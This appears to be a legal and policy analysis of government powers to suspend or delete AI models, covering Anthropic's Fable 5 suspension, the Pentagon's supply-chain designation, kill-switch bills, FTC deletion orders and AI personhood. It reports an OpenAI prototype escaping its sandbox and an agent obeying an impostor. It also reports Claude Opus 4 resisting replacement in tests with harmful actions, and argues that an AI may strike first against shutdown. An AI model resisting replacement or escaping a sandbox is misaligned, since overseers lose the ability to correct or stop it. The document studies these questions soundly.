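The repair to Fable 5 is weaker evidence, because Anthropic trained the new filter during the two weeks after the order and could not have offered it on 12 June. But Fable 5 already passed blocked requests to a less capable model, so Anthropic could probably have diverted nearly all security-related work in the same way until it had a better filter. Programmers would have complained, but most other users would hardly have noticed.

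The government says it tried a milder measure first and Anthropic refused. If Sacks is right about that, the order looks much more proportionate, since Maldonado's scheme allows escalation when a repair fails. However, 90 minutes is not a realistic deadline for a repair. Herrera and Nolan also cite press accounts that officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible with current methods. If those accounts are accurate, Anthropic may have declined to promise something it couldn't deliver, rather than refused to fix a particular flaw.

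Anthropic had also complied with a narrower government request a few weeks earlier, quickly cutting off a global telecommunications firm's access to Mythos, according to a source close to the company. This suggests that officials could have dealt with a suspect partner without stopping the model for everyone.

Some milder measures would not have worked. The Next Web reported that Britain asked for an exemption and was refused. An exemption for British citizens would not have helped much, because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality. Officials would have had to exempt named organisations instead.

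A pause over the first weekend is defensible if officials sincerely thought the danger was serious and could not yet assess it. The case for a complete ban was much weaker by Tuesday 16 June, after Anthropic's engineers had met officials in Washington, but the controls on Fable 5 lasted another two weeks.

### The balance of harm in June

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the harm the suspension caused. Maldonado, citing British lawmakers, writes that hospitals in Britain were using Fable 5 when it went offline. But CX Today's *Anthropic's Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* quotes the MP Alistair Carns as saying hospitals were "piloting" it. A hospital can usually interrupt a pilot without endangering patients, and Anthropic's older models were still available.

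The order also had drawbacks for security. Cybersecurity leaders, including people from Nvidia and Adobe, urged Lutnick to lift it, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*. Defenders use the same skills as attackers to find flaws, so taking away a strong model can delay repairs to some systems.

Loss of trust may be the longest-lasting harm. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) concludes from the episode that a government can withdraw a hosted model at any time without notice. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the risk of depending on one AI provider to the 2008 financial crisis. Customers can protect themselves by paying for a second supplier, but that expense continues long after the order ends.

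The government has cited a danger to justify these costs but has not described it in public. It may have had good evidence, but a court applying the fourth step would have little to weigh against the costs without seeing that evidence.

### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose officials learn that a popular model can help criminals break into hospital computers, and that its developer needs ten days to fix it. A successful attack would cause $1 billion in damage. The risk of an attack is the same on each of the ten days, so each day officials wait to act loses a tenth of the protection they would have gained by acting immediately.

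Officials can disable the model's ability to write exploits, limit access to only vetted customers, or order a full shutdown. A full shutdown costs users $60 million, and two-thirds of that falls on hospitals that rely on the model for scheduling and records. Limiting access spares the hospitals but cuts off most other customers.

| Measure | Takes effect | Risk removed once working | Risk removed over ten days | Cost to users |
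|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled capability | After one day | 60% | 54% | $4 million |
| Restricted access | After two days | 90% | 72% | $20 million |
| Full stop | At once | 95% | 95% | $60 million |

Even a full shutdown leaves some risk, because a few criminals would switch to another model. The expected damage is the chance of an attack multiplied by the damage it would cause. Each measure's net benefit is the share of the expected damage it prevents, minus its cost to users. If the chance of an attack is 2%, the expected damage is $20 million. Disabling the capability prevents 54% of that, or $10.8 million, and costs users $4 million, for a net benefit of $6.8 million.

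| Chance of an attack | Disabled capability | Restricted access | Full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | **$6.8 million** | −$5.6 million | −$41 million |
| 12% | $60.8 million | **$66.4 million** | $54 million |
| 30% | $158 million | $196 million | **$225 million** |

The best measure, in bold, depends on the probability of harm. Officials should leave the model alone below about 0.7%, disable the capability from there to about 9%, restrict access from there to about 17%, and order a full stop above that. Greater damage has the same effect as a higher probability. If the probability stays at 2% but the damage rises to $15 billion, the results are the same as in the bottom row.

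Officials will rarely know the probability this precisely. If they cannot tell whether it is 2% or 12%, disabling the capability is the safest of the three choices, since it is the best choice at 2% and only $5.6 million worse than the best choice at 12%.

The full stop comes out ahead at 30% only because it starts immediately. Officials would do better by stopping the model for two days while they set up restricted access, which would bring a net benefit of $241 million. The same combination is best at 12%, with a net benefit of about $77 million. This supports giving officials the power to order a very short emergency stop, as long as they have to replace it with something narrower when they can.

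The example favours stopping the system in one respect, because it assumes that the harm from an outage is spread evenly over time. In a hospital, the first hours are often the worst, before staff have switched to other methods.

### Irreversible harm and early action

Officials usually learn more by waiting, so they have to decide whether to stop the model while they investigate. In the example, a two-day stop costs $12 million. If the chance of an attack is 12%, the stop prevents about $23 million in expected damage during those two days, so officials should stop the model while they investigate.

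If hospitals could recover three-quarters of the loss by restoring files from backups, the lasting damage from an attack would fall to $250 million, and the two-day stop would prevent less than $6 million of it. Officials should then investigate before ordering the stop. But if the attack would kill patients or publish their records, no later repair could undo the harm, and there is again a case for acting early.

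This is why *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* says that the capacity for rapid shutdown could be crucial for governments. EU law reaches a similar result through the precautionary principle. In a 1998 case about the ban on British beef exports during the BSE crisis, the Court of Justice held that the EU institutions could act before the seriousness of a health risk was fully apparent. EU judges have since ruled that a purely hypothetical risk is not enough to justify such action.

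Stopping a system can also do irreversible harm. Perez compares some shutdowns to those at chemical plants, where an abrupt stop can cause the release that operators want to prevent. Halting an AI agent halfway through changing a hospital's medication records could leave the records in a worse state than before the agent started. For systems like this, the right emergency order may be to finish or reverse the current task and then stop.

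### The switch as a target and a source of outages

Critics of H.R. 9917 argue that a mandatory shutdown mechanism would create new dangers. An attacker who gained control of it, or a mistaken command, could disable services that banks, hospitals and power companies depend on. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece by a group of lawyers and technologists, warns of risks to critical infrastructure and favors rigorous testing and more resilient systems instead.

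CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* compares the shutdown mechanism to an encryption chip the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in government access. A researcher found a serious flaw in the chip the following year. The commentary acknowledges that the chip threatened the secrecy of messages, while a shutdown mechanism threatens the availability of a service.

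The comparison has another weakness. The flaw that Matt Blaze of AT&T discovered let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access, but it did not let outsiders read other people's messages. It is therefore better evidence that the people or systems under a control may evade it than that outsiders will take it over.

A stronger precedent for a takeover comes from Greece, where intruders in 2004 and 2005 used the wiretapping functions built into Vodafone's network to listen to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. For accidental outages, the best comparison is the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent out in July 2024, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Researchers at the University of California San Diego later found signs of disruption at more than 750 American hospitals. Both cases show what can go wrong when one channel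 controls many machines, though neither involved an AI shutdown.

The most direct evidence about AI is on a much smaller scale. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges on the orders of a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. The agent could not reliably check who was giving the order. A developer can reduce this risk by putting the stop control in the ordinary software that runs the model, which can require a cryptographic key or the approval of two employees. However, each extra check slows a genuine emergency stop.

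H.R. 9917 would not give officials their own shutdown switch, so it would add less risk than the word "backdoor" implies. Developers of hosted models can already turn them off, as Anthropic did within five hours of receiving Lutnick's letter, so attackers can already target that mechanism. The risk would grow if the rules required every company to use the same mechanism, because one flaw could expose them all. It would also grow if a law required remotely operated switches in data centres, where a false command could cut off many unrelated customers.

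Graduated controls can keep a stolen password or false alarm from taking the whole service offline, if most staff and automated alarms can only slow a model down or disable one function. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) recommends that developers set thresholds for each step in advance and back them with continuous monitoring. But each additional control is also more software to secure.

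Good backup systems reduce the harm from any outage, so they make it easier to justify switching off a dangerous model. In the invented example, if backups cut the hospitals' losses from $40 million to $5 million, a full stop becomes the best of the three measures once the chance of an attack exceeds about 5%, instead of 17%.

A backup is of little use unless it is independent, because an earlier version from the same developer may share the fault or go offline in the same attack. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio advises businesses to avoid unnecessary dependence on one provider, and Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that smaller companies are the most likely to depend on a single model. Both work for companies that sell security products, but the advice is sensible. However, a small clinic may not be able to pay for a second system and train staff to use it.

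Some practical evidence suggests that graduated controls work. Fable 5's new filter sends the requests it blocks to Opus 4.8, so users lose one function but keep the service. However, the evidence of the filter's success comes mainly from Anthropic and covers a single technique. Anthropic has also not said how many harmless requests the filter blocks. Homeland Security could get better evidence by requiring developers to rehearse partial and full shutdowns with some hospitals and utilities, but the bill's 90-day deadline for the first rules leaves little time for that.

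## Preventing abuse of the power

An official who can stop an AI system could use that power for reasons unrelated to danger. The official could punish a company for criticising the government, or help a company by stopping its rival's model and leaving its own equally dangerous model online. The official could also privately threaten a shutdown to win contract terms they had no right to demand. They could use an order to suppress answers the government dislikes, or keep it in force after the danger has passed to retain control.

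In each case the official would cite safety, and that reason might be partly true, so a court has to infer the motive from other evidence. The best American example is the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk in March 2026. The designation shut the company out of military work but did not stop any model from running, and two courts have disagreed about whether it was legal.

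### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and for two years the Pentagon recorded no security concern about the company. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

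That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that surveillance laws were written without AI in mind. The Pentagon replied that the military, rather than a private company, should decide what its tools may do.

On 24 February Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then accused the company of "arrogance" and barred every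 military contractor from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to defence.

On 4 March Anthropic received two designation letters, each based on a different statute. It had to sue twice because only the D.C. Circuit can review designations under the second statute, as Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) explains.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
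|---|---|---|
| Key wording | An "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | 26 March: judge blocks the designation | 8 April: judges refuse to pause it |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by 2 to 1 |
| Next step | Government's appeal to the Ninth Circuit | Anthropic's request for a rehearing |

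Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) reported that the government said in court it was responding to Anthropic's attempt to limit the military's use of Claude, not to the company's speech. Its lawyers argued that a supplier with such strong views might secretly alter a future version of Claude to enforce them. They said the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly, and that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after the company went public.

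This is a reasonable concern in principle, because a customer cannot fully inspect a model and has to trust its maker to some extent. But the Pentagon originally claimed much more when Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating the contract, wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it cannot access or change a deployed copy and that the Pentagon tests each new version first. The government dropped the claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

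Judge Rita Lin blocked the first designation in March after finding that Anthropic would probably win. She called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to Chambers' *The Department's War with Anthropic*. In August Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied Anthropic due process and exceeded its powers under § 3252. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

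The D.C. Circuit deferred more to the government. In April it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered authorised. He wrote that the statute depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

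The majority also cited tasks Claude had refused, though Anthropic had since resolved those problems, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. The two rulings are compatible on the statutes, since "manipulate" is broader than "subvert". They are harder to reconcile on speech, because both designations arose from the same dispute and the majority rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim.

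On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

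No decision on the request had emerged by early December. Until one does, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and prohibit contractors from using it in Pentagon work. Other agencies can still buy it, and contractors can use it in their other work.

### How a court detects retaliation

A company claiming retaliation in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can then defend itself by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway, not merely that it could have.

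Lin found direct evidence of motive in the officials' statements. Trump and Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's ideology, and Michael had written in his memo that the risk increased when the company began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

She also compared the stated danger with what officials did. Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to supply the military, which makes little sense if he thought the company was a saboteur. Michael wrote his risk memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael told Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract. In April officials discussed using Anthropic's Mythos model in sensitive work. The measures were also far too broad for the stated danger, because they covered agencies with no security role and private business unrelated to the military.

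The government saw the continued negotiations as proof that it had not acted over speech. That would be persuasive if a contract could have removed the danger, but the government also told the court that Anthropic might tamper with Claude whatever the contract said.

The evidence of retaliation was unusually strong because senior officials had expressed their anger publicly. Lin distinguished this case from a 2026 Ninth Circuit case in which hostile remarks in talking points did not prove retaliation because the executive order they accompanied had a legitimate security basis. Retaliation would be much harder to prove against an official who said nothing in public and documented a plausible justification before acting.

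This is a problem for the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, which would send challenges to the D.C. Circuit. If the September ruling stands, judges there may find that a bad motive does not affect the Secretary's authority as long as a covered incident occurred. The company could still argue that the order was unconstitutional retaliation, but the April decision suggests it would struggle to get the order paused while the case is pending.

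A company's warnings about AI can also become evidence against it. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a Trump-aligned think tank supporting the Pentagon cited Anthropic's statements about the dangers of advanced models. If developers expect officials to use their warnings this way, they may stop publishing them, and regulators would know less about the risks.

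### Whether stopping a model restrains speech

A prior restraint is a government order that blocks expression before it happens. American courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down an order that had stopped a newspaper from publishing because of its past articles. A developer could argue that a shutdown is similar, because it blocks millions of future answers, nearly all of them lawful, in response to a few bad ones.

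Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects text that people use a language model to create. In this argument, the speech rights would belong to users and perhaps the developer, not to the model.

Their view that the weights are probably unprotected rests partly on *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State* (1996), in which a mathematician challenged a licence requirement for publishing his encryption program. A federal judge held that his source code was speech. A later appeal ruling did not extend that protection to machine-readable object code, and it never became binding precedent. Weights resemble object code because nobody reads them to learn what their author thinks.

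The government would reply that running an AI system is conduct, or that the system is a product, rather than speech. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop that customers were using for prostitution, because the state objected to the prostitution and not to the books. An AI agent that breaks into a hospital's network also writes text when it issues commands, but officials who stop it are objecting to the break-in.

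This reply is convincing for agents but weaker for chatbots. If officials stop a chatbot because it explains how to make a weapon, they are objecting to information. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat limits on releasing a model, or on access through a programming interface, as an "administrative" prior restraint. They think the government could defend this more easily than a "classic" prior restraint, such as a ban on publishing research. A classic restraint requires a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

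Even an administrative restraint needs safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court said that the censor must either license a film or go to court promptly, and must prove there that the film is unprotected. H.R. 9917 instead makes the company bring the case. A court that treated a shutdown as censorship could therefore find the bill's procedure inadequate.

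If officials ordered a model shut down because they disliked its political answers, calling the model a product would not make the order lawful. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected the idea that a regulator can avoid the First Amendment by targeting a speaker's business relationships. A shutdown order should therefore name the harmful act and, where possible, stop only the function responsible for it.

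### Safeguards and what they cost in speed

Congress put several safeguards into § 3252, including written findings and reports to its committees. The Pentagon's failure to follow them shows where similar rules for AI shutdowns would need to be stricter.

**Published criteria** don't delay an emergency order because officials write them in advance. They also make it harder for an official to invent a danger in order to target a particular company. But nobody can list every danger, so the law also needs a general clause to cover the rest, and an official with a bad motive will probably rely on it. Congress could reduce that risk by allowing only very short orders under that clause.

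**Written findings** might take an hour or two to prepare if a page is enough, and an official could give the order by telephone and send the page the same day. Requiring them achieves little if officials can simply repeat the statute. Hegseth stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but Lin found no sign that anyone had considered one. A finding should list the alternatives and explain why each would fail. Written findings also make it easier to spot later changes in an official's account. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but his declaration a week later left this claim out.

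**Two-key decisions** require a second official to agree. This can take only minutes if someone is always on call, but an unavailable or stubborn official could block an urgent order. The second official also has to be independent. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it himself while negotiating with the company he was assessing. A better rule would let one official order a pause of up to a day and require an independent second official to extend it.

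**Uniform treatment of comparable models** is the most direct protection against favouritism, but also the slowest if officials must test every competitor before acting. Rozenshtein noted that after the June order against Anthropic, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities, and that Hegseth celebrated the order. Neither fact proves favouritism, since officials may have thought the jailbreak made Anthropic's model more dangerous. Officials could settle doubts about favouritism by acting first and publishing the results of the same test on rival models within a week or two. They might then stop harmless models too, just to appear consistent.

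Making shutdown orders expire automatically does not delay the first order, but each renewal takes staff time and can become routine. American presidents have renewed the national emergency declared over Iran in 1979 every year for more than four decades. An independent body should therefore decide whether to renew each shutdown order.

**Reports to the legislature** cause no delay if officials can send them after acting. Hegseth sent congressional committees six identical letters that lacked the required discussion of milder measures. Even a good report may achieve little when the president's party controls Congress. Since the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in 1983, Congress has generally needed to pass a new law, which the president can veto, to overturn an official's decision.

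**Damages for bad-faith orders** would compensate a company for harm that an injunction comes too late to prevent. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, but Lin's ruling awarded no money. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to let people sue federal officers personally for retaliating against speech, so Congress would have to create a remedy. Officials may delay a justified order if they fear a lawsuit. Making the government pay instead of the individual official, and only for proven bad faith, would reduce that fear.

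### The case for checks and the case for speed

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier argue that lawmakers want kill switches but have left it "dangerously unclear" who may use them, what they would shut off and when their use is justified. California's plan, for example, names no decision-maker, and H.R. 9917 does not define "shut down". An official could exploit either gap to use the power improperly.

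Days before the June order, Amodei wrote that officials should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model if third-party assessment showed unacceptable risks. He also called for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", as Rozenshtein reported. Amodei has an interest in such protection, since his company was already fighting the Pentagon in court, but the designation also shows why other developers might want it.

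His proposal suits a decision about whether to release a new model, when waiting a week for an assessment usually does little harm. It is less suitable for a model that is already attacking hospitals.

Mark and Scher warn that administrative procedure may be too slow for AI and that a government that waits for a disaster may respond too late. Their concern is justified if officials have to complete every safeguard before acting, because testing rival models alone could take longer than the three days OpenAI's models spent inside Hugging Face's systems.

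But before issuing an order, an official needs only the criteria, the short written finding and, for anything longer than a brief pause, the second official's agreement. The criteria would already exist, and the other two should take a few hours at most. Reports, comparisons with other models and claims for damages can come afterward. This sequence would still let a dishonest official stop a model for a day, which would do real harm, but much less than an open-ended order would.

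### The danger of never using the power

Officials can also abuse a shutdown power by not using it, as when a government stops a critic's model but ignores a similar danger from a political ally or an important military supplier.

Honest officials may hesitate too, because a shutdown causes visible disruption at once, while nobody may ever know about a disaster it prevented. Officials who have never used the power may also be unsure how to use it. Frightened voters, on the other hand, could press them to shut down a model whether or not it is dangerous. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted to pause development.

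A law could guard against favoritism by requiring the agency to make a decision after every serious incident report. For example, the agency might have 24 hours to issue an order or explain in writing why it did not. An independent inspector could later compare the refusals with the orders to see whether officials had treated similar incidents differently depending on the company involved.

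## Permanent deletion and the interests of the system itself

Officials who suspend an AI system by mistake can let it restart the next day. If they make the developer delete every copy of the weights, the developer can only restore the model by training it again, which may cost more than $100 million and may not reproduce it exactly.

Deletion also destroys evidence. California's Attorney General is suing OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks, and experts on both sides may want to run the prototype again to find out why it left its sandbox. They could not do that if OpenAI had deleted it in July. The surviving logs would show what the model did, but experts could not use them to test how it would act under different instructions.

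Finally, deletion ends the owner's property in the weights, while suspension only interrupts the owner's use of them. These are all reasons to suspend first. Officials can still order a suspended model deleted later, but they cannot restore a model they were wrong to delete.

The best argument for deletion is that someone could steal stored weights. Governments have faced a similar choice over smallpox. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, but two laboratories, in the United States and Russia, still hold the virus because member states keep postponing its destruction. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might justify deletion. Even then, officials should first have to prove at a hearing that no storage would be secure enough. The "clear and convincing" standard from *Addington* would suit a permanent measure.

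### The FTC's deletion orders

The FTC has made several companies delete models because of how they obtained or used people's data. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* traces the practice to a 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm that had misrepresented how it would use information gathered through a Facebook app. The firm had to destroy the data and any algorithms derived even partly from it. Three later orders were settlements.

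Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had switched on facial recognition for most users without asking them, and had kept photos it had promised to delete when users deactivated their accounts. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 30 days to destroy those photos and 90 days to destroy any model developed "in whole or in part" with biometric data from the app's users. Everalbum had to confirm the destruction under penalty of perjury. The words "in part" made the order broad enough to cover a model even if Ever photos were a small share of its training data.

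WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, offered a weight loss app called Kurbo to children as young as eight. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, it paid a $1.5 million penalty for illegally collecting children's data. Under the settlement, which a federal court approved in March 2022, the company had to destroy data it had collected without proper parental consent, unless it later obtained consent. The law firm Wiley's *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022) reports that the company also had 90 days to destroy models developed with children's data from Kurbo.

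Rite Aid, the pharmacy chain that accepted a five-year ban on facial recognition, had to delete the images its system had collected and any algorithms built from them. It also had to tell third parties to do the same, according to the FTC, which mattered because outside vendors had supplied the technology.

Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, argued that a company should not profit from illegally collected data or from an algorithm developed with it. According to Mintz (2024), she said the FTC's authority to order deletion came from its power to order relief "reasonably tailored" to a violation. No court has properly tested that claim. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel note that the FTC can often get settlement terms it might not win in court, and Everalbum gave up its right to judicial review. A company that fought a deletion order could cite *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021),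 in which the Supreme Court held that the FTC's power to seek injunctions did not let it recover money for consumers. The FTC could reply that deletion is much closer to an injunction than a payment is.

*Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, a critical study of deletion as a remedy, considers it often inappropriate. The study observes that regulators first used deletion against models built from unlawfully gathered data, then extended it to models whose use causes harm. This distinction is important for dangerous AI systems because every copy of a model is a product of the wrong when the wrong lies in how a company built it, while a ban on the harmful use will usually be enough when the wrong lies in how people use it.

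The FTC now seems less interested in deletion. Commissioner Mark Meador said in March 2026 that people view it as one of "the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). The same day, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the AI company Clarifai to train facial recognition models. The settlement did not require any deletion. Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of wrongdoing, said in April that it had deleted 3 million photos and the models trained on them (Reuters, *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny*).

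The FTC has also set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing company, as Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* describes. An agency can later lift a restriction on a product, but it cannot restore a deleted model.

### Destroying a model as an infringing copy

Copyright law offers a second route to deletion. Under 17 U.S.C. § 503(b), a court that finds infringement may order "the destruction or other reasonable disposition" of the infringing copies. The section also covers moulds, masters and other articles that someone could use to make such copies. A copyright owner could therefore argue that a model is either a copy or equipment for making copies. According to *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), the second argument could apply to a model with many other uses, and even to other parts of the service around it.

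The same paper calls deletion an "exceptionally harsh" remedy, because it wastes all the computing power spent on training and adds little to a permanent injunction except irreversibility. Section 503(b) does not require judges to order deletion, and the "other reasonable disposition" it allows could include locking the weights away.

No American court has decided whether a model is a copy of the works it was trained on, according to Lemley and Cooper's *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (2026). The question arises because models sometimes memorise works, meaning their weights hold enough of a text or image to reproduce it closely. Cooper and James Grimmelmann argue in *The Files are in the Computer* (2024) that how a work is stored should not matter, since computer chips can already contain copies under existing law. Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to ask how easily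 someone can extract the work. Under that approach, a model contains a copy if a simple prompt produces most of a novel, but it may not if elaborate efforts produce only a few lines.

European courts disagree. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs because it had never contained or stored them, according to Mondaq's *U.K. High Court Issues First Major Ruling On Generative AI And IP*. Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal a year later.

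A Munich court reached the opposite conclusion about song lyrics in ChatGPT, also in November 2025. On 31 July 2026 it applied the same reasoning to Suno, a music generator, in a case about six songs. Suno argued that its model held only mathematical patterns. Conventus Law reports that the court compared the weights to an MP3 file, which also discards detail but still contains the song. The German music rights society GEMA had repeated some prompts up to 176 times to get a match, but the court considered one matching output per song enough. It granted an injunction and held Suno liable for damages. GEMA had not asked it to destroy the model, and Suno can appeal.

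If an American court found that a model was a copy, it could presumably order the model destroyed, and Lemley and Cooper warn that removing individual works from a trained model is not a simple alternative. But rights holders may prefer money. In July 2026 a judge approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, according to National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026). The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files but let it keep its models.

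### When one law requires deletion and another forbids it

H.R. 9917, a U.S. House bill, would require a company under an emergency order to preserve the model's weights, the opposite of what an FTC deletion order requires.

The duty to preserve a model's weights could conflict with a duty to delete them if the FTC won an order to delete a model that Homeland Security had already shut down. The Everalbum settlement contains a sensible solution. It let the company keep anything another law required it to keep, as long as the company told the FTC what it had kept and why, and confirmed the deletion within 30 days after that requirement ended. But H.R. 9917 does not say when the duty to preserve weights ends, so the deletion might never happen. Congress could end the duty once the related investigations and lawsuits are over.

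### Whether the system itself is owed a hearing

The owner of a model has a right to a hearing, but the model does not, because due process protects a "person" and American law does not treat an AI system as one. Corporations are legal persons because the law has made them so, and a legislature could in principle do the same for AI.

At least three US states have legislated against legal personhood for AI. Idaho prohibited granting it in 2022, North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred government bodies from granting or recognising it in 2024. All three laws also cover animals. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further and declare AI systems nonsentient. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons", but the EU never created that status.

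The state laws do not bind Congress, and they do not rule out every form of protection. Animals are property and cannot sue, but cruelty laws limit what their owners may do to them. A law could likewise require developers to keep the weights of retired models without making those models legal persons.

### Anthropic's promises about retired models

Anthropic has adopted such a rule voluntarily. In November 2025 it promised to keep the weights of publicly released models and of every model deployed for significant internal use from then on. Before retiring a model, the company interviews it about its development and deployment and records any preferences it expresses about future models, but does not promise to act on them.

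Anthropic tried the process on Claude Sonnet 3.6. The model's answers about its retirement were mostly neutral, but they included requests for a standard interview process and for more help for users attached to a particular model. The company then wrote a standard protocol and published a support page. Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process.

Anthropic gives several reasons for the policy, including safety, research and the wishes of users. Its most speculative reason, it says, is that models may have morally relevant experiences. The safety concern is that in fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced and, when it had no other option, sometimes took harmful actions to avoid replacement. Anthropic hopes that making retirement less threatening to models will make such behaviour less likely.

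None of this gives a model a legal right. Anthropic can change the policy, and a valid court order to delete a model would override it. If the company broke its promise, the FTC might accuse it of deceiving customers, but that claim would protect customers rather than the model. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the pledge as going beyond anything he had seen at other laboratories, but he also wanted some form of continued access to retired models.

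### The case for protecting AI systems

The simplest argument for protection is precaution. Lawfare notes that Anthropic says it is "deeply uncertain" whether Claude is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter morally. If there is even a small chance that deletion would wrong such a being, storing the weights is worth the price of a hard drive. But this argument gives officials little reason to hesitate before switching off a dangerous system.

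In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein make a different argument that does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious. They imagine a powerful AI system whose goals conflict with human goals. People have reason to shut it down before it harms them, and it has reason to resist or strike first. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

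Some invented scores illustrate this. If neither side attacks, each gets 3 points. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 4 and the victim 0. If both attack, each gets 1. Attacking earns one point more whatever the other side does, so both attack and each get 1 point instead of 3.

Salib and Goldstein would change the incentives by giving AI systems rights to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries. Humans and AI systems could then both gain from trade, which a conflict would end. If trade raises the reward for peace from 3 points to 5, attacking a peaceful partner is no longer the better choice. But a side that expects an attack will still attack, because it then gets 1 point instead of none. Salib and Goldstein think that a bare right not to suffer needless harm would do little for human safety, so their argument supports economic rights more directly than a right against deletion.

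Their proposal also requires that each side can keep a bargain and needs what the other offers. A much more capable system might eventually have little to gain from trading with people.

### The case against

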